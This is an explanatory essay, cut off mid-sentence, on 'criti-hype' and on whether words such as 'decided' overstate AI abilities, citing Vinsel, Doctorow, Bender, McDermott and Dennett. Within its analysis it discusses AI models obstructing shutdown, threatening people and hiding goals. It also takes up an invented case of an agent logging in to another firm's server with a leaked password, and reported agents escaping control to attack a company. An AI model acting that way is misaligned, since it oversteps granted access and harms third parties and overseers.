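# Criti-hype and the charge that claims of AI agency inflate what AI can do

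## What does "criti-hype" mean?

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts, and so spreads, the exaggerated claims of the people who sell it. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a February 2021 essay on Medium, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He criticized journalists and academics who wrote about social media, self-driving cars or artificial intelligence (AI) as though the sellers' claims were accurate and only the consequences were open to argument.

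Vinsel's argument was about the critics, but people now also use the word against AI companies, arguing that a firm that warns the public its product is dangerous is also advertising it as powerful. The word often appears alongside a separate complaint, pressed by the linguist Emily Bender, that using verbs such as "decides" and "understands" for software implies abilities it lacks. Much of the confusion in arguments about AI hype comes from treating these accusations as one.

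### Vinsel's argument

Vinsel begins with the boosters, who are entrepreneurs, start-up press offices and enthusiasts promising that AI, blockchain or the "sharing economy" will soon remake society. He then turns to the critics, in a passage that Doug Belshaw reproduces in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel writes that they "invert boosters' messages". They keep the picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with harms, as if they had covered the start-ups' press releases "with hellscapes". His short definition of criti-hype is criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

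A sales pitch contains a claim about what the technology can do and a judgement that this is good. The kind of critic Vinsel describes disputes only the judgement. The claim, which investors and customers have to believe before they pay, goes unchallenged and gains the endorsement of someone with no obvious reason to flatter the company.

Criticism is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do. If a program really can predict how any citizen will vote, a critic who says so and objects is describing the program accurately. Showing that an article is alarming is therefore not enough to support the charge. The accuser needs evidence that the technology cannot do what the critic claims.

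Vinsel borrows a companion phrase, "wishful worries", from David Brock, a historian of computing. These are worries about problems that would be nice to have, because having them would mean that the technology worked. John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*, applies the phrase to the antidepressant Prozac. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer had feared that a drug that made people "better than well" might leave them less than fully human. Horgan replies that Prozac works no better than older antidepressants, which on his reading of the research barely beat placebos, so it was never going to perfect anyone. Psychiatrists still argue about how well these drugs relieve depression, but relieving depression is far from perfecting healthy people. Horgan also guesses that many readers ignored Kramer's philosophy and simply wanted the pill, in which case the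 warning served as an advertisement.

Kevin Kelly, the technology writer, is more forgiving in The Technium's *Wishful Worries*. He defines hype as "wishful thinking with the intent to make it happen", and thinks that nobody brings a complicated new thing to market without some of it. He also accepts worry, because people need to imagine an invention's harms as well as its benefits, but he thinks they go wrong when they start writing laws about harms for which they have no evidence. His example is the academic work on the ethics of human cloning, which has no human clones to study.

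Kelly's own essay shows a weakness in his rule. He wrote in 2022 that no car drives itself, but Waymo, Google's sister company, had been carrying passengers around the Phoenix area without a driver since 2020. A worry can be wishful one year and practical a few years later, and a rule that waits for evidence of harm helps little with harms that would be hard to undo.

### Social media and control over minds

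Vinsel's main example is the belief that social media companies can control what people think. He finds it in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which former employees of the big platforms describe how the products hook and steer their users, and in the work of Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow summarised Zuboff's thesis at Boing Boing in 2020, before the word criti-hype existed. On his account, she holds that companies have used machine learning to shape behaviour so effectively that people can no longer act as free customers, rewarding good firms and abandoning bad ones. On this view, that gives the companies a permanent advantage, which neither breaking them up nor ordinary privacy rules would remove. Doctorow thought the thesis gave Big Tech "far too much credit".

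Vinsel answers with Facebook's own emotional contagion study, which Adam Kramer of Facebook published with two academic co-authors in 2014. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the feeds of some of 689,003 users. It withheld a share of friends' positive posts from some users and a share of negative posts from others, then counted the positive and negative words in what the users themselves wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, about one fewer in every thousand words they wrote.

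The largest effect had a Cohen's d of 0.02. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who devised it, suggested 0.2 as the mark of a small effect, ten times the size of this one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the treated group would write less cheerfully than a random person from the untreated group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With hundreds of thousands of participants, a researcher can be confident that so slight a difference exists, but it is a very odd basis for talk of mind control.

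According to the study, this tiny effect, spread over all of Facebook, would add up to hundreds of thousands of altered expressions of emotion a day. That is fair, but it describes a weak influence on a great many people, not strong control over anyone. The experiment also measured only the words people typed during one week, not what they bought, how many hours they lost or what years of use did to them. So the study is strong evidence against the claim that these companies can install moods or opinions at will, but it gives little evidence about whether their products are bad for people.

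Doctorow discusses a different Facebook experiment in *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, a 2022 post in his newsletter, Pluralistic. Facebook tried to raise turnout at a US election among 61 million users, and 280,000 extra people voted. Doctorow gives the effect as 0.39%, or just over four additional voters in an average precinct of 1,100. His figures are slightly inconsistent, since 280,000 out of 61 million is 0.46%, or about five voters, but the effect is small either way. He goes too far when he adds that margins of that size do not decide US elections, because Joe Biden carried Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of one per cent. But a general push to vote brings out people on both sides, so to swing a close state Facebook would have to aim it at one party's supporters.

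Doctorow thinks the exaggeration matters because Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium for their claimed ability to persuade. He notes that Procter & Gamble saw no fall in sales after it cut $100 million a year from its online advertising. This is thin evidence on its own, since Procter & Gamble's brands are already well known and an unknown firm might have fared differently. He finds it strange that critics who distrust these companies on audience figures and billing believe their claims that the product works. He says the platforms are good at finding likely buyers. In an interview on the podcast Machines Like Us, he gave the example of a company that shows advertisements for cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders, which wastes less money on people who would never buy one but doesn't change anyone's mind.

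Not everyone thought this refuted Zuboff. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) summarized Doctorow's rebuttal as the view that the problem is monopoly and not surveillance, and answered, "I think it's both." He argued that surveillance capitalism has features of its own that make it incompatible with a free society. That argument doesn't require advertising to control people's minds. A company that records everything a person reads has power over that person even if its advertisements barely work, so a critic who argues this way is not committing criti-hype.

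### Research money and the two costs

Vinsel's essay is harshest on universities. He writes that since at least the 1990s, scholars have won substantial grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. Many of them, "though certainly not all", repeated the most dramatic promises of the scientists and executives, and some expanded on them. At worst, he writes, they became "the professional concern trolls of technoculture".

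He traces the pattern to the Human Genome Project. The US agencies that paid for it reserved between 3 and 5 per cent of their genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications, an unusually large sum for that kind of work. The pattern continued with nanotechnology when Congress included societal and ethical concerns in its 2003 nanotechnology law. The National Science Foundation later funded university centres to study nanotechnology in society.

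This arrangement could bias scholars' judgement. Funding for ethics is a share of the funding for the science, which is won by promising a revolution, so a scholar who concludes that the revolution is unlikely weakens the case for the next grant. That incentive doesn't prove that any particular scholar exaggerated, and some of the worries turned out to be ordinary and useful. The genome money also paid for work on whether insurers and employers would discriminate against people on the basis of their genes, a matter on which Congress legislated in 2008.

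One of the two harms Vinsel names is false credibility. When a professor or a documentary repeats a company's boast as a warning, the boast gains credibility that the company's press office could not have given it. Doctorow's post on Barack Obama illustrates this. In a speech at Stanford University, the former president blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people, and Doctorow imagines Google adding the accusation to its sales material to show that even Obama says its data makes its advertisements unstoppable.

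Criti-hype also distracts people from real but duller problems by drawing their attention to imaginary ones. Vinsel returned to this point in 2024. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary on the website of the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, he complained that progressive academics publicly denounce the harms of technology but then choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which cannot be causing much harm now.

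The distraction argument is strong where budgets are fixed, as in a university department with three posts to fill. It is weaker for public concern, which can grow. There is also a good reason to study a technology early. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's effects are plain, industries and habits have formed around it and changing course is expensive. Vinsel's complaint applies most to researchers who assume the promised future will arrive without asking how likely that is.

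He says that technology carries real risks, but he objects to critics who take their list of risks from the industry's list of promises. His argument does not imply that frightening forecasts must be wrong, or that boosters' forecasts must be. Doctorow takes the same position. He thinks that advertising systems help swindlers find vulnerable people and that the dominance of a few companies has wrecked trust in public institutions, and neither charge depends on the companies being geniuses.

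### From critics to companies

The meaning began to broaden within a day, when Doctorow took up the word on 2 February 2021 in Pluralistic's *Criti-Hype* (2021). His examples included the technologist who repents in public, whom the writer Maria Farrell had called the "prodigal tech bro". Doctorow observes that when such a man confesses to being an evil genius, the point is to claim genius. Doctorow puts in the same class AI scientists who announce that their work will soon cause mass unemployment. They seem to admit a sin while promising more than their systems can deliver.

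This changes the accusation. Vinsel's critic stands outside the industry and repeats its claims, perhaps in good faith. The repentant insider gains if people believe the claims and is their source, or close to it, so "feeds on hype" no longer quite describes him.

Two years later, Yann LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, recommended Vinsel's essay on Twitter. He described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" while mirroring the hype of the technology's advocates. The idea of mirroring comes from Vinsel, but "imagined" assumes that the dangers aren't real, which is what a critic of AI would want to argue about. It is also a little awkward that LeCun was a senior employee of the company whose powers Vinsel's main example was meant to deflate.

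In the notes to a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, Vice applied the term to people who predict that AI will destroy humanity, and suggested that they are "selling something". The podcast's makers admitted that their own newsroom was often fond of criti-hype. Belshaw, who has worked in education technology, uses the term more broadly. He has met criti-hype around online courses, digital badges and cryptocurrency as well as AI, and he glosses it as "poison tomorrow", the reverse of the industry's promise of jam tomorrow. He blames online attention, which goes to things that are either amazing or terrible. Used this broadly, the term can cover a critic who predicts doom without borrowing anything from a sales pitch.

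### Three charges under one word

From here on, "hype" means claims about a technology's powers or future that go beyond the evidence and serve to promote it. A claim must meet both conditions, so an honest mistake that promotes nothing is not hype, and neither is a well-supported claim that happens to sell something.

An agency claim is a statement that an AI system decides, plans, wants or creates on its own. Such a claim isn't always hype. "The program decided to refuse the loan" may be harmless shorthand for a score that fell below a threshold. Hype also doesn't require an agency claim. For example, a forecast that AI will double a country's economic growth can be hype even if it doesn't describe AI as acting on its own.

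Vinsel's amplification charge is that critics spread the sellers' claims by accepting them and objecting only to the consequences. Bender's language charge is that mental and social vocabulary makes AI systems seem more capable than they are. It can apply to anyone who writes about AI, including people with no view on its dangers. The marketing charge, which grew out of Doctorow's evil geniuses, is that AI companies warn about their products because the warnings help to sell them or help the companies to shape regulation in their favour.

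Suppose a company announces that its new model "decided" to break into another firm's computers during a test, and calls for strict licensing of all such models. A columnist repeats the story and demands a ban. A sceptic dismisses it all as criti-hype.

If an independent laboratory repeated the test and saw the same break-in, the columnist would be right about the facts, though she had not checked them. The result would not resolve the charge about language, because the laboratory would have observed commands running on a computer, and a linguist could still deny that anything "decided" to issue them. It also would not show why the company made its announcement, or whether the licence it wants would keep smaller rivals out of the market.

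Each charge has to be answered separately. Private emails might show that the company's executives are truly frightened, which would rebut the accusation that they are cynics. But frightened people can misread a test, so the emails would not help establish whether the break-in happened. An editor might answer the language charge by replacing "decided to break in" with "ran commands that gave it access" throughout the column, but if the company had made the story up, the column would still be spreading it.

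## How can the words used about AI overstate what it does?

People have objected to writing that a program "decided" something for nearly as long as programs have been able to keep up one side of a conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to reply to whatever a person typed. Some rules swapped "I" and "you" and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" got the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Others looked for a keyword, such as "everybody", which could prompt a question about whom in particular the user was thinking of. The best-known version imitated the kind of psychotherapist who turns patients' statements back into questions, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world.

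The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes how badly Weizenbaum misjudged the users of his program ELIZA. He expected that anyone who saw its rules would realise that it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and psychologists talked excitedly about using it to give more people access to therapy. The tendency to credit fluent software with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

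Bender explains the effect using linguistics. Readers interpret a sentence by inferring what the writer must have been trying to convey with those words, given what reader and writer know about each other, rather than by extracting a meaning contained in the sentence. To do this they have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so by reflex, even when no mind produced it.

Weizenbaum did not tell his secretary that ELIZA understood her, and he published its rules. Users attributed a mind to it anyway, so careful wording by journalists and companies could not remove the whole illusion. Bender blames some of the illusion on design, particularly the chat format and software that prints "I".

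### Wishful mnemonics

Ten years after ELIZA, the AI researcher Drew McDermott made the same complaint about his own colleagues. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to researchers who gave their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. These names are mnemonics, which remind the programmer what a piece of code is for but don't affect what the computer does. McDermott wrote that a researcher who uses them this way is "merely begging the question", because he has assumed what he was supposed to show, and that he is most likely to fool himself. He told the researcher to call the procedure G0034 and then see whether he could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, summarising the paper, says such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do.

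McDermott also proposed a test for some programs of the time, which stored facts as networks of labelled points. In these programs, "happiness is a state of mind" became a link from a point labelled HAPPINESS to a point labelled STATE-OF-MIND. His test, reproduced in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, was to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 and see whether you still admire the program. The computer does exactly what it did before, and the change removes only what the English words suggested to the reader.

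McDermott's best example was the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the late 1950s. He thought the name had caused a lot of pointless excitement about something that solved puzzles, and that its inventors should have called it the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

McDermott's complaint was narrower than people sometimes make it. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Danger of suggestive terminology*, he grants that naming code by its purpose is "liberating and enlightening" in ordinary programming. Anyone can check whether a procedure called SORT has put a list in order, but there is no agreed way to check whether a program understands. McDermott also wrote that the researcher begs the question "until proven innocent", so he was asking for evidence and left open whether a machine could supply it.

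The blog post applies his charge to LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about runaway AI worked out many of their arguments, so the fault is not limited to people selling AI. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) discusses a 2021 paper on fallacies about AI in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the phrase and extended it to the names of tests. If researchers call a set of questions a test of reading comprehension, journalists will almost inevitably report that a machine reads better than people, even though the program has only done well on those questions.

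### The octopus and the parrot

Bender's own version of the argument begins with a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Bender (2024) recalls that they wrote it in reaction to widespread claims about language models. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to calculate which words are likely to come next. Bender and Koller separate form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate. Those intentions are mostly about things outside language, such as a sunset or a debt. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data contain only one side of the relation.

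They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages along an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in his place. The other islander doesn't notice while they are discussing sunsets. Then he sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how his friend's attempt at building one turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it can only send back something vague and complimentary. When the islander finally writes that an angry bear is chasing him, says he has some sticks, and asks what to do, the octopus cannot help him.

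Bender and Koller's octopus story has proved a poor guide to how well language models perform. They gave a message about a bear to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it returned text that would not help someone being chased. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, sticks and catapults because people have written a great deal about all of them, while the octopus heard only two correspondents. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that they never defined meaning as giving good answers. But if a system can lack meaning and still give the islander advice that saves him, its lack of meaning no longer tells him what it will get wrong, and that was what made the argument useful outside philosophy. The argument also covers only models trained on text alone, and developers now train them on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code as well.

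In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about other problems, including energy use, training text that over-represents some people's views, and collections of data too large for anyone to document. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper before it was published, and says that the company fired her.

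On language, the paper argues that readers themselves supply the coherence they find in the output. One of its examples involves no boastful wording. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Because the Hebrew was fluent, the police saw no sign of an error in it and took it for what the man had said.

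"Stochastic parrot" then became a slogan, and people often use it to mean a program that only repeats what it has seen. The paper's definition doesn't imply this, because a system can combine words by probability and still produce sentences or working computer code that nobody has written before.

### What Bender would write instead

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the objection to the term "AI" itself. They treat it as a marketing term that lumps together unrelated technologies, so that a chatbot's fluency lends credibility to, say, software that supposedly identifies criminals from their faces. They prefer to talk about automation and to ask what exactly a company is automating. They also favour deliberately unimpressive names for chatbots, such as "synthetic text extruding machine", because they regard ridicule as a legitimate way to fight hype.

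The point about lumping is a good reason to name the particular system whenever possible. It applies less to a single model that translates, writes code and describes photographs, which is now a common product. The insulting names reverse the fault that McDermott complained of, and a label chosen to make a system look stupid is no better as evidence of what it can do.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to verbs of thinking, such as "think", "recognize" and "understand", and to related nouns, such as "reasoning" and "skills". They also object to "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can ignore. They reject words for conversation because saying that a person "asked" a chatbot a question, or that it "told" her something or "lied", credits it with wanting to communicate. They also reject verbs that make the software the doer,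 as in "ChatGPT helps the students", and words such as "co-write" that present it as a colleague.

Critics of wording that credits AI with agency would instead describe what people use a system to do, spelling out the input and output where possible. They would call a model "good for" a task, never "good at" it. For example, "the AI recognises tumours" becomes something like "radiologists use the software to mark areas of a scan that resemble tumours in earlier scans". The new sentence is longer, but it makes a reader wonder how often the marks are wrong and what the radiologist does about them.

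Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, has decided to say "AI products" because "AI tools" sounds like something offered out of goodwill. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, also insist on "products" in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. They think that talk of machines learning, thinking and deciding lets large companies control the debate about regulation. Lawyers have a further reason to like the word, since courts have long held manufacturers responsible for defective products.

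Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, doubts that describing AI in human terms matters much. People talk the same way about pets, appliances and the weather, and he suspects they are only using familiar, easy vocabulary, without committing themselves to a view of what the thing is. That is surely true when someone says a dishwasher "refuses" to start. But AI differs from a dishwasher in that people ask it for legal advice and its makers advertise its reasoning. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to run experiments on how far the wording itself changes what people believe.

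### Who decided?

The verb "decided" also affects who gets the blame. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this effect to grammar. Readers expect the subject of a verb such as "says" to be a speaker who means to say something, so "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the software as that kind of speaker, and "decides" presents it as the person in charge.

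Bender's encyclopedia article draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed four reasons why responsibility blurs once an institution computerises its decisions. Many people have worked on the system, software makers deny liability in their licences, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is the easiest thing to blame. Bender's newest example is Diella, a chatbot that the Albanian government set up to help citizens use public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if awarding a contract takes judgement, then ministers who accept the software's output are avoiding the judgements that voters elected them to make. Bender is right about responsibility, but a crooked official might do worse than a bad program, so the argument doesn't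 settle whether the contracts would be less corrupt. The people who choose the program's criteria would still be making the decision, but Albanians could no longer see them doing it.

Removing the mental verb from a sentence about AI does not show who made the decision. "The system returned a score below the threshold" leaves out the bank just as "the AI decided to refuse the loan" does. An honest version is "the bank refused the loan because the applicant scored below a threshold that its credit committee had set". It also matters which person the writer names. Bender cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the human closest to an accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, and so protects the organisation that built and deployed the system.

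Bender and Inie don't mention that a sentence that mentions only people can make those people sound more in control than they were. When a system derives its own settings from data, nobody at a bank or an AI company picks each output, and often nobody can explain a particular one.

### One word, two meanings

These complaints are fifty years old, yet the vocabulary has kept spreading. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) offer an explanation in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. They call it strategic when a speaker gains from different listeners taking the word in different senses. Their name for the practice is "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

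Their example is the word "agent". In everyday speech, an agent is someone who acts on purpose and may be held responsible for it. In AI engineering, the word covers a program that takes inputs and produces outputs, and an "agentic" system is a loop in which the model generates text, other software runs any command in the text, and the result goes back to the model, until some condition stops it. Google's description of agents for customers mentions reasoning, planning and "a level of autonomy to make decisions". A buyer who reads that may picture an employee. If the product then fails, or a critic objects that software has no autonomy, the engineers can answer that "agent" is only their name for the loop.

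Researchers also use words that overstate what AI does. In an influential paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Yet the paper's title says the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

LaCroix and colleagues' charge applies even if nobody intends the confusion, as long as outsiders will foreseeably take the everyday meaning, institutions reward the ambiguity, and the speaker could have picked another word. Despite the word "strategic", this makes the charge closer to one of negligence than of lying, and more plausible as a result. It also applies to many people, since scientists have always borrowed everyday words. LaCroix and colleagues concede that this can be fruitful. For example, psychologists' work on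 reward and learning inspired a family of computer algorithms, which neuroscientists then used to explain how dopamine cells behave. But they think the audience has changed, because up to the 1990s such metaphors circulated mostly among specialists who knew their limits.

The paper ends with a table that translates loaded terms into literal ones, and two of its entries show how hard this is. The table replaces "hallucination", the usual word for false statements in a model's output, with "output divergence from training distribution". But an earlier passage explains that a model prints a made-up citation because it is a likely sequence given the training data, which is nearly the opposite. The entry for "introspection" states that a model does not access its internal states when it outputs descriptions of them. Researchers are testing that claim by altering a model's internal activity and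 checking whether its reports change to match, so a literal definition can also assume something that has not been settled.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) credits human comparisons with real advances, such as chain-of-thought prompting, but identifies five assumptions that researchers have carried over from people without enough thought. Two of these are that a model has to reason in natural language and that tests written for humans are the right way to measure it. On this view, human-like words are a problem partly because they stop engineers from noticing abilities that no human has.

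### Goals as causes

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe rely on misleading talk of goals. In the story he attacks, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a model acquires a goal during training that its makers did not intend, and then has reason to hide that goal, to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Seymour answers that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that people run repeatedly, with no inner life and no persistence between runs. In his view, researchers may speak of its goals because this "predicts well in a range of tested circumstances", but the goal is then only a name for a regularity in the output. In the catastrophe story, he writes, that name is treated as a real cause that can produce further goals.

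The mistake he describes is easy to make. Suppose researchers see a model's outputs obstruct a shutdown in several tests. They conclude that it has a goal of staying switched on, and then use that goal to explain the obstruction. A doctor in Molière's last play reasons the same way when he explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to induce sleep.

But a regularity has some cause. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because a sensor trips a switch, and an engineer can open it and find the mechanism. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a large language model, so researchers don't know whether something inside steers many different outputs towards the same result. The comparison with a thermostat doesn't settle that question. A system can also acquire subsidiary goals without having an inner life. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned to play with no reward except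 for the result of the game, yet it protects its queen because players who lose their queens tend to lose. Seymour's point about persistence fits a model on its own better than it fits an agent, which by LaCroix and colleagues' definition includes a memory.

Seymour's point about "tested circumstances" is stronger. If researchers infer a goal from a few hundred staged tests, they can use it to predict what a model will do in similar situations. But it is weak evidence that the model would hide its aims for years and then take over a bioweapons laboratory.

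### The case for mental words

Seymour mentions the intentional stance only to concede that it has some use. Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher who named it, saw it as close to a complete theory of what beliefs and goals are. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. You can work from its physics, or from its design, as when you assume that an alarm clock will ring at the time you set. Or you can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Only the last is practical for a chess computer. Nobody could trace the electrons or follow the code in time, but a player who assumes that the machine wants to win and can see the board will predict most of its good moves.

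Dennett held that describing a thing in terms of goals is justified when it gives you better predictions than you could get more simply. This was his answer to the objection that his view makes it too easy to attribute beliefs. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best possible place, but this lets you predict nothing about the lectern that you couldn't have predicted without it. A thermostat barely qualifies, since "it switches on below 20 degrees" covers everything it does, while a chess computer qualifies easily. Dennett liked to cite a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the code contained that instruction, but the remark was true of how the program played, and an opponent could use it.

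Dennett and Bender disagree about what the words mean as well as about machines. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict it richly and reliably by attributing beliefs to it, and that there is no further fact to find. Bender holds that "told" and "lied" require an intention to communicate and someone who is accountable for what was said. Dennett did not defend the industry's habits, though. In 2023, he called in The Atlantic for laws against "counterfeit people", meaning software that passes itself off as human.

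Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who has also worked at DeepMind, first circulated "Talking About Large Language Models" in 2022. The paper considers someone who asks a model who was the first person to walk on the Moon. Shanahan writes that the person is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the enormous body of text that people have written. "Neil Armstrong" is the right continuation, but a bare model can't check it against anything, and for Shanahan belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood by looking at the world. He accepts "knows" and "believes" as convenient shorthand, but advises people to regularly remind themselves how the system works so that they don't mistake the shorthand for a theory.

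His argument is about the model alone, not the larger system around it. Once engineers connect a model to a search engine, a camera or a robot arm, the system's behavior starts to depend on the state of the world. Mental words then mislead less, and he expected each such addition to make them more reasonable. In a 2023 Nature paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A chatbot playing someone afraid of being switched off need not fear anything, but if it has an email account, it can send the threats a frightened person would send. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* makes a similar point about OpenAI's agents, which cannot feel excitement but can act as though they do.

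According to Freire and colleagues, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that the impression of talking to a speaker quickly wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with today's models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over many turns, and that better performance might only mean a stronger ELIZA effect. Both replies are fair, but if better performance can never count in favour of using a mental word for a machine, it is hard to see what could. McDermott had at least asked for something that would convince him.

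Plain descriptions of AI can also mislead. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples of left-wing writers and magazines describing AI as software that predicts the next word, including Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete". The article complains that people who accept this as the whole truth then treat questions about what AI can do, now and in future, as settled. Language models do work by predicting words, but knowing this tells us about as much about their abilities as knowing that a chess program moves pieces tells us about how well it plays. To correctly predict the word after "17 times 23 is", for example, a model has to get the multiplication right.

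In practice, people often need a description of an AI that helps them prepare. If a security manager connecting an agent to a company's network thinks of it as a text generator, she may block only the one website that worries her. If she asks what somebody determined to finish the task would try next, she will also think about stored passwords, other machines and the backup server, which will make her network safer even if she is wrong about the agent's inner life.

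### Rewriting "the agent decided"

McDermott's renaming test can be adapted to the sentence "the agent decided to enter another company's systems". In an invented case, simpler than any of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, engineers want to measure how well a model can hack. They connect it to software that runs any command it outputs, and instruct it to find a file on a practice server. They mistakenly leave the test machine online, and nobody checks the commands before they run. The first attempts fail. The model then outputs commands that search the web, find a leaked password and use it to log in to another firm's server, which holds a copy of the file.

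The sentence can be rewritten without mental verbs and with the people included: "Engineers connected a model to software that ran its commands without checking them, told the model to find a file, and left the test machine online. After the model's attempts on the practice server failed, it output commands that logged in to another firm's server with a leaked password. The instructions had not mentioned that server." The model is still the subject of a verb, but the subject of a verb need not be an agent, as in "the boiler exploded".

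The rewriting no longer suggests that the agent thought about staying out and went in anyway, or that it knew the server belonged to somebody else and that this mattered. It also removes any hint of curiosity or ambition and no longer presents the engineers as bystanders. If the record of the run contains a line such as "this server is outside the test, but I will try it", the rewriting has to report that the model output that line before the login. It can leave open whether the line was part of a deliberation or only looks like one.

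In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball maintains that the real counter-argument to the industry's doomsayers is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. When a model breaks into another firm's server, better framing removes the suggestion that the machine made up its mind, and makes clear whom the firm should bill. But the model has still logged in without authorisation, by a route no engineer had planned, after the planned routes had failed. The firm still has to change its passwords, and the same model on the same connection is just as likely to do it again.

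Rewriting a claim about AI to name the people involved can also go too far. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, reports him as saying that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they did what people had set them up to do. If he means that people had given them the tools and loosened the safeguards, he is right, and the point is worth stressing. But it can also sound as if somebody had arranged for them to attack that company, and according to The Nation, the agents escaped OpenAI's control. Naming the engineers in the invented case doesn't make them guilty of a break-in either, because the main US computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally gain access without authorisation, and nobody in that case did.

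The engineers could then test whether a mental phrase, such as "it was trying to get the file", should go back in. They can run the test a few hundred times with changes, removing the leaked password in some runs and putting the file within easy reach on the practice server in others. If the outside logins stop when the file is easy to reach, and commands for another way in appear when the password is gone, then "trying to get the file" predicts what the model does better than a list of its commands would, and the engineers should say so in their report. If the same commands appear whatever they change, the phrase adds nothing to the list. "Decided" would need more evidence, because it implies that the agent could have stayed out for a reason. One way to look for that would be to add an instruction that other firms' servers are off limits and see whether the logins stop.

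## Does agency language or a warning change what people believe?

The language, amplification and marketing charges all assume that reading the words leads people to believe more about AI. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption by giving similar groups of people different texts and comparing their answers. Swapping human-like verbs for plain ones changes very little in a single sitting. Stories of catastrophe do change some opinions, though some of those changes would not help sell AI.

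### Human-like verbs and plain ones

Emily Bender's objection to verbs such as "decides" is partly a prediction about readers, which she has helped to test. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping apps, and wrote a human-like and a plain version of a short pitch for each product. An assistant called Cameron, for example, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. The 954 participants always saw one product of a pair described in human-like language and its rival in plain language. They then chose which product they would trust for their own use, chose which they expected to give its users better output, or answered both questions.

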